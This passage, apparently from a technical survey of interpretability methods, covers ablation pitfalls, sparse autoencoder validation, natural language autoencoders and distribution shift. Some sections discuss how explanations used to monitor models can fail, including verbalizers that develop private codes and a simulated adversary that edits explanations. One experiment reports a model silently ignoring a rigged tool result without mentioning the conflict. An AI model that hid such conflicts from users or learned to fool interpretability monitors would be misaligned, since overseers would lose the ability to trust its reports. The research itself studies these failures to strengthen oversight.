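The opposite error is to conclude that the model does not use a feature when it does. Suppose two latents each add 1 to a score, and the model classifies a review as positive if the total exceeds 0.5. Ablating either latent alone leaves a score of 1, so the classification stays the same, but ablating both lowers the score to 0 and changes the classification. Someone who tested the latents one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Feature splitting can create this situation.

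When researchers ablate a component, later components that are normally inactive can also compensate for it, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 work cited by Makelov and colleagues.

Patching can also miss a signal shared across attention heads. Wu and colleagues trained a patch on the combined output of GPT-2's layer 8 attention heads, and it changed the answer as intended about 48% of the time. A patch on any single head never worked, and a patch on the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time.

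If a model keeps deceiving users after researchers ablate a "deception" latent, the latent may be irrelevant, or another pathway may have produced the same behaviour. Ablating related latents as a group can reveal this redundancy, but testing every group is impractical. Eighty active latents form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. Researchers can also hold later components at their original values to stop them compensating for the ablation, but this also blocks any influence the feature normally has through those components.

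### Discovery scores and causal effects

Testing every latent by intervention takes a lot of computation, so researchers often shortlist latents by scoring how strongly their activity correlates with the behaviour of interest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examined how well such scores predict the effect of editing a latent.

A feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

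Guo and colleagues compared correlation-based scores with a prediction from the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the activation changes. If an edit adds $\Delta(h)$ to the activation and $F$ is the output, the average predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each, on eleven tasks such as recalling capital cities, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. Latents were selected on 7,063 prompts, and effects were measured on 1,755 others.

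In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A score based on activations had selected 39 latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, although this edit was four times larger than ablating the 23rd, which raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the main comparison supports it. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe.

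The probe's figures are below 50% partly because it read only the last token. It predicted no effect for latents that fired only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

The choice of score also affected which latents a researcher would select. In 28 comparisons across models and tasks, the latent ranked highest by the gradient had the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the activation-based score and once for the probe. Sets chosen by gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every model and task tested.

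The gradient is reliable only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's highest recorded activation, the gradient's prediction was badly wrong for most latents. They also state that their measure does not show whether a latent is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism behind a behaviour. Activation-based scores remain useful for finding candidate latents, but establishing a latent's effect requires an intervention.

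### Better labels and better steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that are easy to label are also good for steering the model. They used 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, covering five SAE types and six sparsity levels. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

The label score was SAEBench's measure of label quality. For the steering score, they steered with 100 latents from each SAE while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The final score was the harmonic mean:

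$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

This scoring penalises side effects heavily. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any scale scores 0.

SAEs with better labels were only somewhat more likely to steer better. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents, and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each of these two correlations comes from only 15 SAEs, and the confidence interval for the negative one includes zero, so it is not firm evidence that better labels make steering worse.

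Wang and colleagues suspected that label scores and steering scores would correlate more strongly if latents with little effect on the output were excluded. They therefore selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were about 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method, but their correlation with label scores fell to about zero.

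These results compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same SAE. But one would expect only a weak relationship between label scores and steering scores, because these labels describe the text that makes a feature fire, and many features promote words with a different meaning. A label score therefore cannot replace a steering test, and a poor steering score does not mean that the label is wrong.

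### From a successful edit to a claim about the model

A successful, well-controlled intervention supports the claim that the specific edit, at the strength used, changed the output in the observed way on the prompts tested. This may be enough for someone who only wants to suppress a behaviour. Claiming that the model normally uses the feature also requires evidence from unedited runs.

Makelov and colleagues found such evidence for a residual-stream direction in GPT-2. On ordinary prompts, the direction's value separates sentences by which name comes first. The attention heads that compute this information write to the direction, and the heads that select the name read from a similar one, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (random directions would have about 0.03). Earlier signals at that token must also pass through the residual stream, so none can bypass the patch. The successful patch therefore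 confirmed a route that the researchers could also trace through the heads that write and read the information.

Many published claims have less support. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, identify three common problems: an edit affects several behaviours, it works on one input but not on a similar one, or several features appear to control the same behaviour, with no evidence of which is the real cause. They argue that researchers making a claim should name a stable unit, predict the effects of editing it and specify what would count as failure.

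For the "sentiment" latent, a researcher could predict that swapping its value between positive and negative film reviews will reverse at least 80% of the model's verdicts without changing its plot summaries. The researcher could also name the later components that read the latent and predict that giving them its original value will remove the effect. The claim would be wrong as stated if only half of the verdicts changed, or if the effect remained when those components received the original value.

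## Error signals available while an explanation is in use

Researchers run label tests and interventions in advance, on inputs they have chosen. Someone reading an explanation of a new input has no correct explanation to compare it with and rarely has time for experiments. Suppose an SAE monitors a customer-service model, and its explanation of one conversation lists "refund request" and "polite tone". The reader needs a number, computed from that conversation alone, that is high when the explanation is wrong and low otherwise.

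### The size of the residual

The cheapest candidate is the share of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild:

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

Measuring the share of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct takes almost no extra computation, because the SAE has already computed $\hat{x}$. If that share is usually about 15% but is 60% on one input, the listed features describe that input unusually badly.

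A small residual share is much less informative than a large one. If the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary's only direction lies along the first axis, the SAE's reconstruction is (3, 0), which captures 9 of the 10 units of squared length, or 90%. But if the model's output is the second number, the explanation omits everything that determines the output. The activation (3, −1) has the same reconstruction, explanation and 10% residual, but the opposite output, so no threshold on the size of the residual can separate the two cases. Such a threshold also can't distinguish this model from one whose output is the first number, for which the explanation would be complete.

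Residuals in trained models contain usable information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tests whether SAE features preserve evidence that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The study trained one detector on reconstructions and another on residuals. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection from the reconstruction was weaker, and much of the lost signal was in the residual. Residuals gave better detection than reconstructions in all ten combinations of model and SAE, and differences in vector length, document length and vocabulary did not explain the pattern. A developer who edits SAE features to remove a document's traces may therefore leave traces in the residual.

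*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) provides a second example. It uses PatchCore, a system that finds defects in photographs by comparing each patch of an image with the most similar patch from normal images. The paper's SAEs decompose the difference between the two patches' activations, rather than the activations themselves. Across 40 image categories, PatchCore's average AUC was 0.872 with the full difference and 0.837 with the SAE's reconstruction alone. With only the residual, the part the SAE did not explain, the average was 0.870, just 0.002 lower than with the full difference.

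The SAEs had only 64 latents each and were typically trained on about 20 images. Their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the originals, which leaves roughly three quarters of the squared length in the residual, unlike the small but decisive residual in (3, 1). The reconstruction or the residual alone does nearly as well as the whole, so much of the evidence of defects must be present in both. De Santis and colleagues add the residual back after every edit because new defects may not resemble the ones in the SAE's training images. Their best combination of edits reached 0.886 with the residual and 0.855 without it.

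### Change in the output

A more direct check is to run the rest of the model twice, once from the real activation and once from the reconstruction, and compare the outputs. Over a large collection of text, researchers report the loss added, which is the rise in the model's average prediction error. That calculation needs the true next token. On a live input, one can instead compare the two sets of output probabilities, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

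$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ from the real activation and $q_i$ is its probability from the reconstruction. The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

This check exposes the problem with (3, 1) because the output changes from 1 to 0. It requires an extra partial run of the model for each layer examined. It can miss a loss that affects only later output, for instance if the reconstruction preserves the next word but drops a fact required two paragraphs later.

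The bigger gap is that the check does not involve the labels. The reconstruction depends only on the latents' numerical values, so shuffling all the labels would not change the result. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from EleutherAI, describes a version that includes them. A language model used each neuron's explanation and the surrounding text to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. The researchers then substituted these predictions for the real values in a sparse MLP. The loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the MLP's whole output with zeros, and an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

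Those labels evidently contained too little detail to replace the computation. Better descriptions can do more, as Tigges and colleagues showed with their neuron descriptions. But predicting every unit's value with a language model is far too slow for routine monitoring.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others on one prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and trace contributions backwards from the predicted word, through the active features, to the words of the prompt. Transcoders never match the MLPs exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, each holding the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's. An error node has no label and no inputs, so any influence traced back to it stays unexplained.

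Suppose the score of the predicted word gets 4 units from feature A and 1 unit from an error node. Feature A in turn gets 3 units from words in the prompt and 1 unit from another error node. The share of influence that leads all the way back to the prompt is

$$0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$$

This is the graph's replacement score. The completeness score is more lenient, because it gives credit for nodes with partly explained inputs. It averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The predicted word has weight 1 and an explained share of 0.8, and feature A has weight 0.8 and an explained share of 0.75:

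$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78$$

Both scores improve on the size of the residual because they weight each error by its estimated effect on the output. They also apply to a single prompt and show where in the model the explanation is incomplete. But a high score does not establish that the graph is right. A transcoder can produce the MLP's output by a different computation, which creates no error node. The usual method also copies the model's attention pattern from the original run, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The scores, like the loss added, would also be the same if every label were wrong.

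### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Explanations are more likely to fail on inputs unlike those that researchers used to train the dictionary and write its labels, so another approach is to flag such inputs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained SAEs on several layers and calculated the average latent values $\mu_{c,l}$ for each class $c$ at each layer $l$. For a new image, they took the class $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicted and compared the image's latents $z_l$ with the average for that class:

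$$S = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \cos\left(z_l,\ \mu_{\hat{c},l}\right)$$

where $L$ is the set of layers. An image with a low score counts as unfamiliar.

The test's average AUC on a transformer classifier was 0.924 across eight collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed an average of 26% of the unfamiliar ones, from 3.5% for handwritten digits to 84% for the hardest collection. On ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, its AUC was 0.896, barely above the 0.893 of the best method that does not use SAEs.

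These rates would produce many false alarms in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the test flags about 74 of them and 495 familiar ones, so only 13% of its warnings are correct.

Even a correct warning shows only that the input is unfamiliar, not that the explanation is wrong. A good label may still be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, while one that was wrong from the start is also wrong on familiar inputs. Karmacharya and colleagues, however, had a vision-language model label the latents and found that the labels of the latents active on an image matched its content better for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This is a difference between groups of images, so it does not give the probability that a label is wrong on a particular flagged image.

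### Explanations in sentences

All of these signals apply to explanations built from a fixed list of features. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences and seem to come with their own error signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together, both of which start as copies of the model being explained. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor (AR) sees only that text and predicts the activation. Training makes the following error small:

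$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

This formula does not require $z$ to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This step alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a good reconstruction and penalizes it for drifting too far from its initial style. This raises the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

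NLA texts can be informative. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned that language well before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

NLA explanations also contain many false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text the activation came from. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text gave a performer's real name, and the explanation gave three different invented names.

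Some unsupported claims may still be true. For example, an NLA may correctly report that the model suspects a trick even though the text contains no evidence of this. The explanations also carry a lot of real information, since a judge model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and that even false details tend to relate to the subject. They recommend reading NLA explanations for themes.

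### Why good reconstruction does not expose false claims

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cats" for inputs about dogs and "dogs" for inputs about cats. The reconstructor learns from these texts, so it learns to turn "cats" into the activation for dogs, and the reconstruction is perfect even though every description is false.

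In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's texts. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a practical way to check for private codes.

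Dingeto tested Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the NLA's overall score was 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Paraphrasing the explanation hardly affected this score, but masking its content words ruined it. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the explanation's gist, so the verbalizer incurs almost no penalty for a wrong detail.

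The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Changing claims one at a time can also miss details that matter jointly, just as ablating one latent at a time can miss a feature split across several latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

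Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose with longer training. They also cite Zhang and Turner, who started NLAs from different kinds of summaries and found that explanations of differing plausibility gave similar reconstruction accuracy.

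Lek and colleagues also point out that training can fail to reward the verbalizer for a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the two that remain still average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. For any guess of length 1, the expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, so training gives the verbalizer no reward for saying "horizontal".

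### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues' solution, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" distinguishes between them, so the verbalizer is rewarded for using it. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

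| Model explained | Anthropic's release | Standard method, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported, and the new reward does not check them against the text either.

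In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 500 steps of ordinary training with 50 steps in which a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims in the explanations and penalised verifiably false ones. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, but the natural language autoencoder (NLA) became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. A judge that has only the text also can't assess claims such as "the model suspects a test", which are often the reason for using an NLA.

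Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the model being explained. During training, small linear classifiers attached to the model predict chosen content from its activations, which keeps that content easy to read. Anyone can then train a new probe and check the verbalizer's claims against it. On Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto simulated an adversary who edits explanations to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the AUC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it.

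RECAP had little measurable effect on the model's ability to predict text. But the developer must choose the content in advance, so the method does not protect against false claims about anything else. It also requires access to the model's training, and Pythia-160M is very small by current standards.

### Disagreement between explainers

If two explanations of the same activation conflict, at least one of them is wrong. DECODE applies this idea by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each label image features as "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain". (De Santis and colleagues made a similar comparison.) In DECODE, pairs of models agreed on 68% to 81% of the labels, but much of this agreement could be due to chance. GPT used the three labels for about 35%, 64% and 1% of features in the main experiments, and two labellers choosing at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time.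 Editing features according to any of the three sets of labels improved the detector, so a disagreement does not always matter in practice.

The simplest comparison for NLAs is between explanations of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final token's explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the same verbalizer wrote all ten explanations from activations with similar content, so any systematic error would recur too.

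Agreement between different kinds of methods is better evidence. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to give Opus 4.6 the answer 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.

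Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features across many texts. However, the comparison is poor at detecting false details because NLA claims are often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history can support an explanation's theme but not the name of the king it mentions.

### Methods with stated error rates

Several statistical methods do come with a guaranteed error rate, but for tests that researchers run in advance on many inputs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for latents associated with sentiment in Pythia-70M. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with sentiment by luck. Enkhbayar therefore gave each latent a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to sentiment beyond that. A classifier received both,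 and each latent $j$ got the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff. For a latent with no real association, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones arose by luck. The method selects all latents above the lowest threshold $t$ for which

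$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed, so at most 11 had equally strong negative scores.

The guarantee depends on knockoffs that imitate the latents correctly, and Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation. SAE latents are usually zero and never negative, so the true error rate could differ from 10%. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents represent noise or spurious correlations does not follow, because a latent can also fail if the test was too weak or if it represents something other than sentiment. Guo and colleagues note that this kind of error control does not test what happens when someone intervenes on the feature.

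In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests features by ablation. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop once an effect seems clear, which makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. An anytime-valid test remains valid whenever they stop.

A betting game can test a feature-based explanation while it is in use. The player starts with a stake of 1 and, for each prompt, bets half the current stake that ablating the feature will change the output more than ablating a control. If the feature has no special effect, each bet is a coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.5, so the expected stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6, enough to reject chance at the 5% level.

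Testing many features requires larger stakes. The e-BH procedure, which Khera uses, reports $k$ out of $m$ features at a false discovery rate of $q$ only if each has a stake of at least $m/(qk)$. To report 50 features out of 1,000 at a rate of 10%, each needs a stake of 200, or 14 straight wins in this game. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds even if the features are strongly correlated, as SAE latents often are.

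*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies anytime-valid methods to patching and ablation results more generally, including evaluations that researchers redirect towards suspected failures during testing. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes a wider procedure in which researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, check it on models they have not yet examined, and then intervene with controls.

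These methods could give a user good reason to trust a dictionary's "refund request" latent in general, but they don't give the probability that it is misleading in a particular conversation. A false discovery rate of 10% describes a list of features, and a valid ablation test describes an average over prompts like those tested.

### Calibration against known failures

A signal is calibrated if its value corresponds to a measured failure rate. For example, researchers might collect 1,000 explanations that they know to be right or wrong and find that 30% of those with a residual above a certain size are wrong. A user who saw a residual that large would then know how seriously to take it.

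| Signal | How to compute it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the residual | Compare the activation with its reconstruction | Inputs the dictionary represents badly | Small but decisive residuals; wrong labels |
| Change in the output | Run the model from the reconstruction | Missing information that affects the output | Wrong labels; effects outside the output compared |
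| Graph completeness | Add up influence from error nodes | Unexplained steps on one prompt | Wrong labels; a different computation with the same result |
| Unfamiliar-input score | Compare latents with their usual pattern | Inputs unlike the training data | Errors on familiar inputs |
| NLA reconstruction | Rebuild the activation from the text | Texts with too little information | False details; private codes |
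| Disagreement | Compare two or more explanations | Errors that the explainers do not share | Shared errors |

None of these signals has that kind of calibration for claims about a model's own computation. The nearest equivalents are for claims about the input text, whose truth researchers can check. Dingeto's probe ranked true claims above false ones very well, but only for content chosen in advance, and an AUC does not give the probability that a particular claim is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared recurrence and deletion with whether claims were true, and found only general tendencies.

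Bazzani and Mossing show how researchers could obtain known answers about the model itself. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. Whenever the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then used the NLA's text to try to determine whether the mark had influenced the answer. The judge's accuracy rose during the first 100 steps of training, but neither further training nor any of the changes to the NLA improved it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

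## Validity on inputs unlike the training data

An explanation can fail on new text even if neither the model nor its SAE has changed. SAE training minimises an average error over one collection of text, so the SAE's dictionary mostly covers what is common there. The model usually learned from a much wider range of text. If a customer-service model receives a letter in Russian, its activations may depend on directions that hardly mattered in the text used to train the SAE.

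Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B for educational web pages, where its explained variance was 0.719. The same SAE reached 0.693 on United Nations debates, 0.571 on chemistry texts and 0.455 on Russian. The size of the drop varies between SAEs. A public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B lost little on Russian (0.657, against 0.672 on web text) but fell to 0.551 on chemistry.

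### Extra features and wrong features

An SAE rarely has no active latents on unfamiliar input, and more may fire than usual. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 only on clean children's stories, so that any typo would be new to it. When every word contained a typo, the number of latents that fired rose by nearly 30%. They interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from the damaged text. But the SAE was also trained only on clean text, so it may need more latents to reconstruct an unusual activation. Counting latents cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

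Familiar concepts can also mislead an SAE when they occur in a new combination. Take the earlier dictionary of pairings, with latents such as "positive film review", and suppose its training text contained no negative gadget reviews. Write $f$ and $g$ for the film and gadget directions and $p$ and $n$ for positive and negative. A negative gadget review has the activation $g + n$. Latents cannot be negative, so the closest reconstruction is

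$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + g) + \tfrac{1}{2}(n + f)$$

This explanation uses "positive gadget review" and "negative film review" at half their usual strength and loses half of the squared length. Both labels were right on the training text but are wrong on this input.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this kind of shift on artificial data with three concepts. The training data contained the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features for each activation instead of relying on a trained encoder, recovered all three concepts. Some failures on new inputs may therefore come from the encoder rather than the directions in the dictionary.

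### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric explanation for these failures. For any one kind of text, most of the activations' squared length lies along a few main directions. These directions can rotate when the kind of text changes, but the dictionary stays fixed after training.

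They define the main directions through the matrix

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[h h^\top\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation. The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average squared length of the activations along one of them, with the largest first. The first $r$ eigenvectors span the active subspace. The dictionary has a comparable subspace, spanned by the $r$ directions in which its features are most concentrated. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ are the matrices that project an activation onto these two subspaces, the faithfulness gap is

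$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 when the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are perpendicular.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and $r = 1$. The dictionary's direction is (1, 0), and new text rotates the active direction by 30 degrees, to about (0.87, 0.5). Then

$$\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

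The squared entries sum to 0.5, so the gap is about 0.71. Projecting the new activation onto the dictionary's direction keeps (0.87, 0) and loses 0.5² = 0.25, or 25% of the squared length.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how far the active subspace can move between the old text and the new:

$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}} \lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

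Here $\gamma = \lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}$ measures how clearly the main directions stand out from the rest. If $\gamma$ is large and $M$ changes little, the active subspace cannot have rotated far. This limits the dictionary's own gap only if the dictionary was well aligned with the old subspace.

The other bound connects the gap to the loss. Let $L(\Pi)$ be the average squared length lost by projecting new activations onto a subspace. Then

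$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the eigenvalues are those of the new text. The middle term is the avoidable loss, the amount by which the dictionary's subspace does worse than the best subspace of the same size. Any gap has a cost, and the cost grows with the square of the gap. In the example, if all new activations have length 1 and lie along the rotated direction, both limits equal 0.25, which is exactly the loss.

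Despite its name, the gap measures the size of activations, not which parts of them the model uses. In the earlier example, with activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), a dictionary that points along the first axis has a gap of zero, although the output depends entirely on the second number. An SAE also doesn't rebuild activations by projecting them onto $r$ directions. The dictionaries in these experiments had 32 times as many directions as dimensions, so some of their directions lay outside that subspace.

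The measured gaps support the account better for transcoders than for SAEs. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The GPT-2 transcoder's gap rose from 5.89 on familiar text to 9.79 on financial filings, while the GPT-2 SAE's gap rose only from 9.76 to 10.98. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a gap of about 10.8, so the SAE's main subspace was not far from a random one even on familiar text.

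### Adding latents or moving directions

One repair is to add latents. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second SAE with 1,024 latents to predict the first one's residual on the new text, then added the two outputs. Explained variance on Russian rose from 0.455 to 0.725 and stayed the same on web text. Retraining the whole SAE on the UN debates gave an explained variance of 0.850 on them, compared with 0.774 for the add-on, but lowered it on web text from 0.719 to 0.515. The add-on keeps the old latents and their labels, but its own latents also need labels.

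Lim and colleagues instead keep every latent and move its direction. Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), needs only a sample of unlabelled activations from the new text. It first rotates the dictionary's main subspace onto the new active subspace, changing the directions as little as possible. It then usually refits the directions to reconstruct 2,048 new activations, with penalties for leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. The encoder does not change, so the same latents fire at the same strengths. One run takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 39 minutes and 4 hours for retraining on 100 million tokens.

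Transcoders and SAEs were tested on three kinds of new text: web pages published after the models were trained, financial filings, and misleading prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. The main causal score is the drop in the target word's logit when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the size of the change when all features are removed. Both changes are measured from the model's output when it runs on the transcoder's or SAE's reconstruction. The table gives the scores for web pages, filings and misleading prompts, in that order.

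| Explainer | Unchanged | Retrained | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.02 / 1.03 / 0.74 | 1.12 / 1.03 / 0.53 | 1.49 / 1.62 / 0.96 |
| Pythia transcoder | 1.09 / 0.83 / 1.02 | 1.32 / 0.82 / 1.39 | 1.35 / 1.65 / 1.69 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 0.80 / 0.67 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 1.28 | 0.87 / 0.81 / 1.30 |
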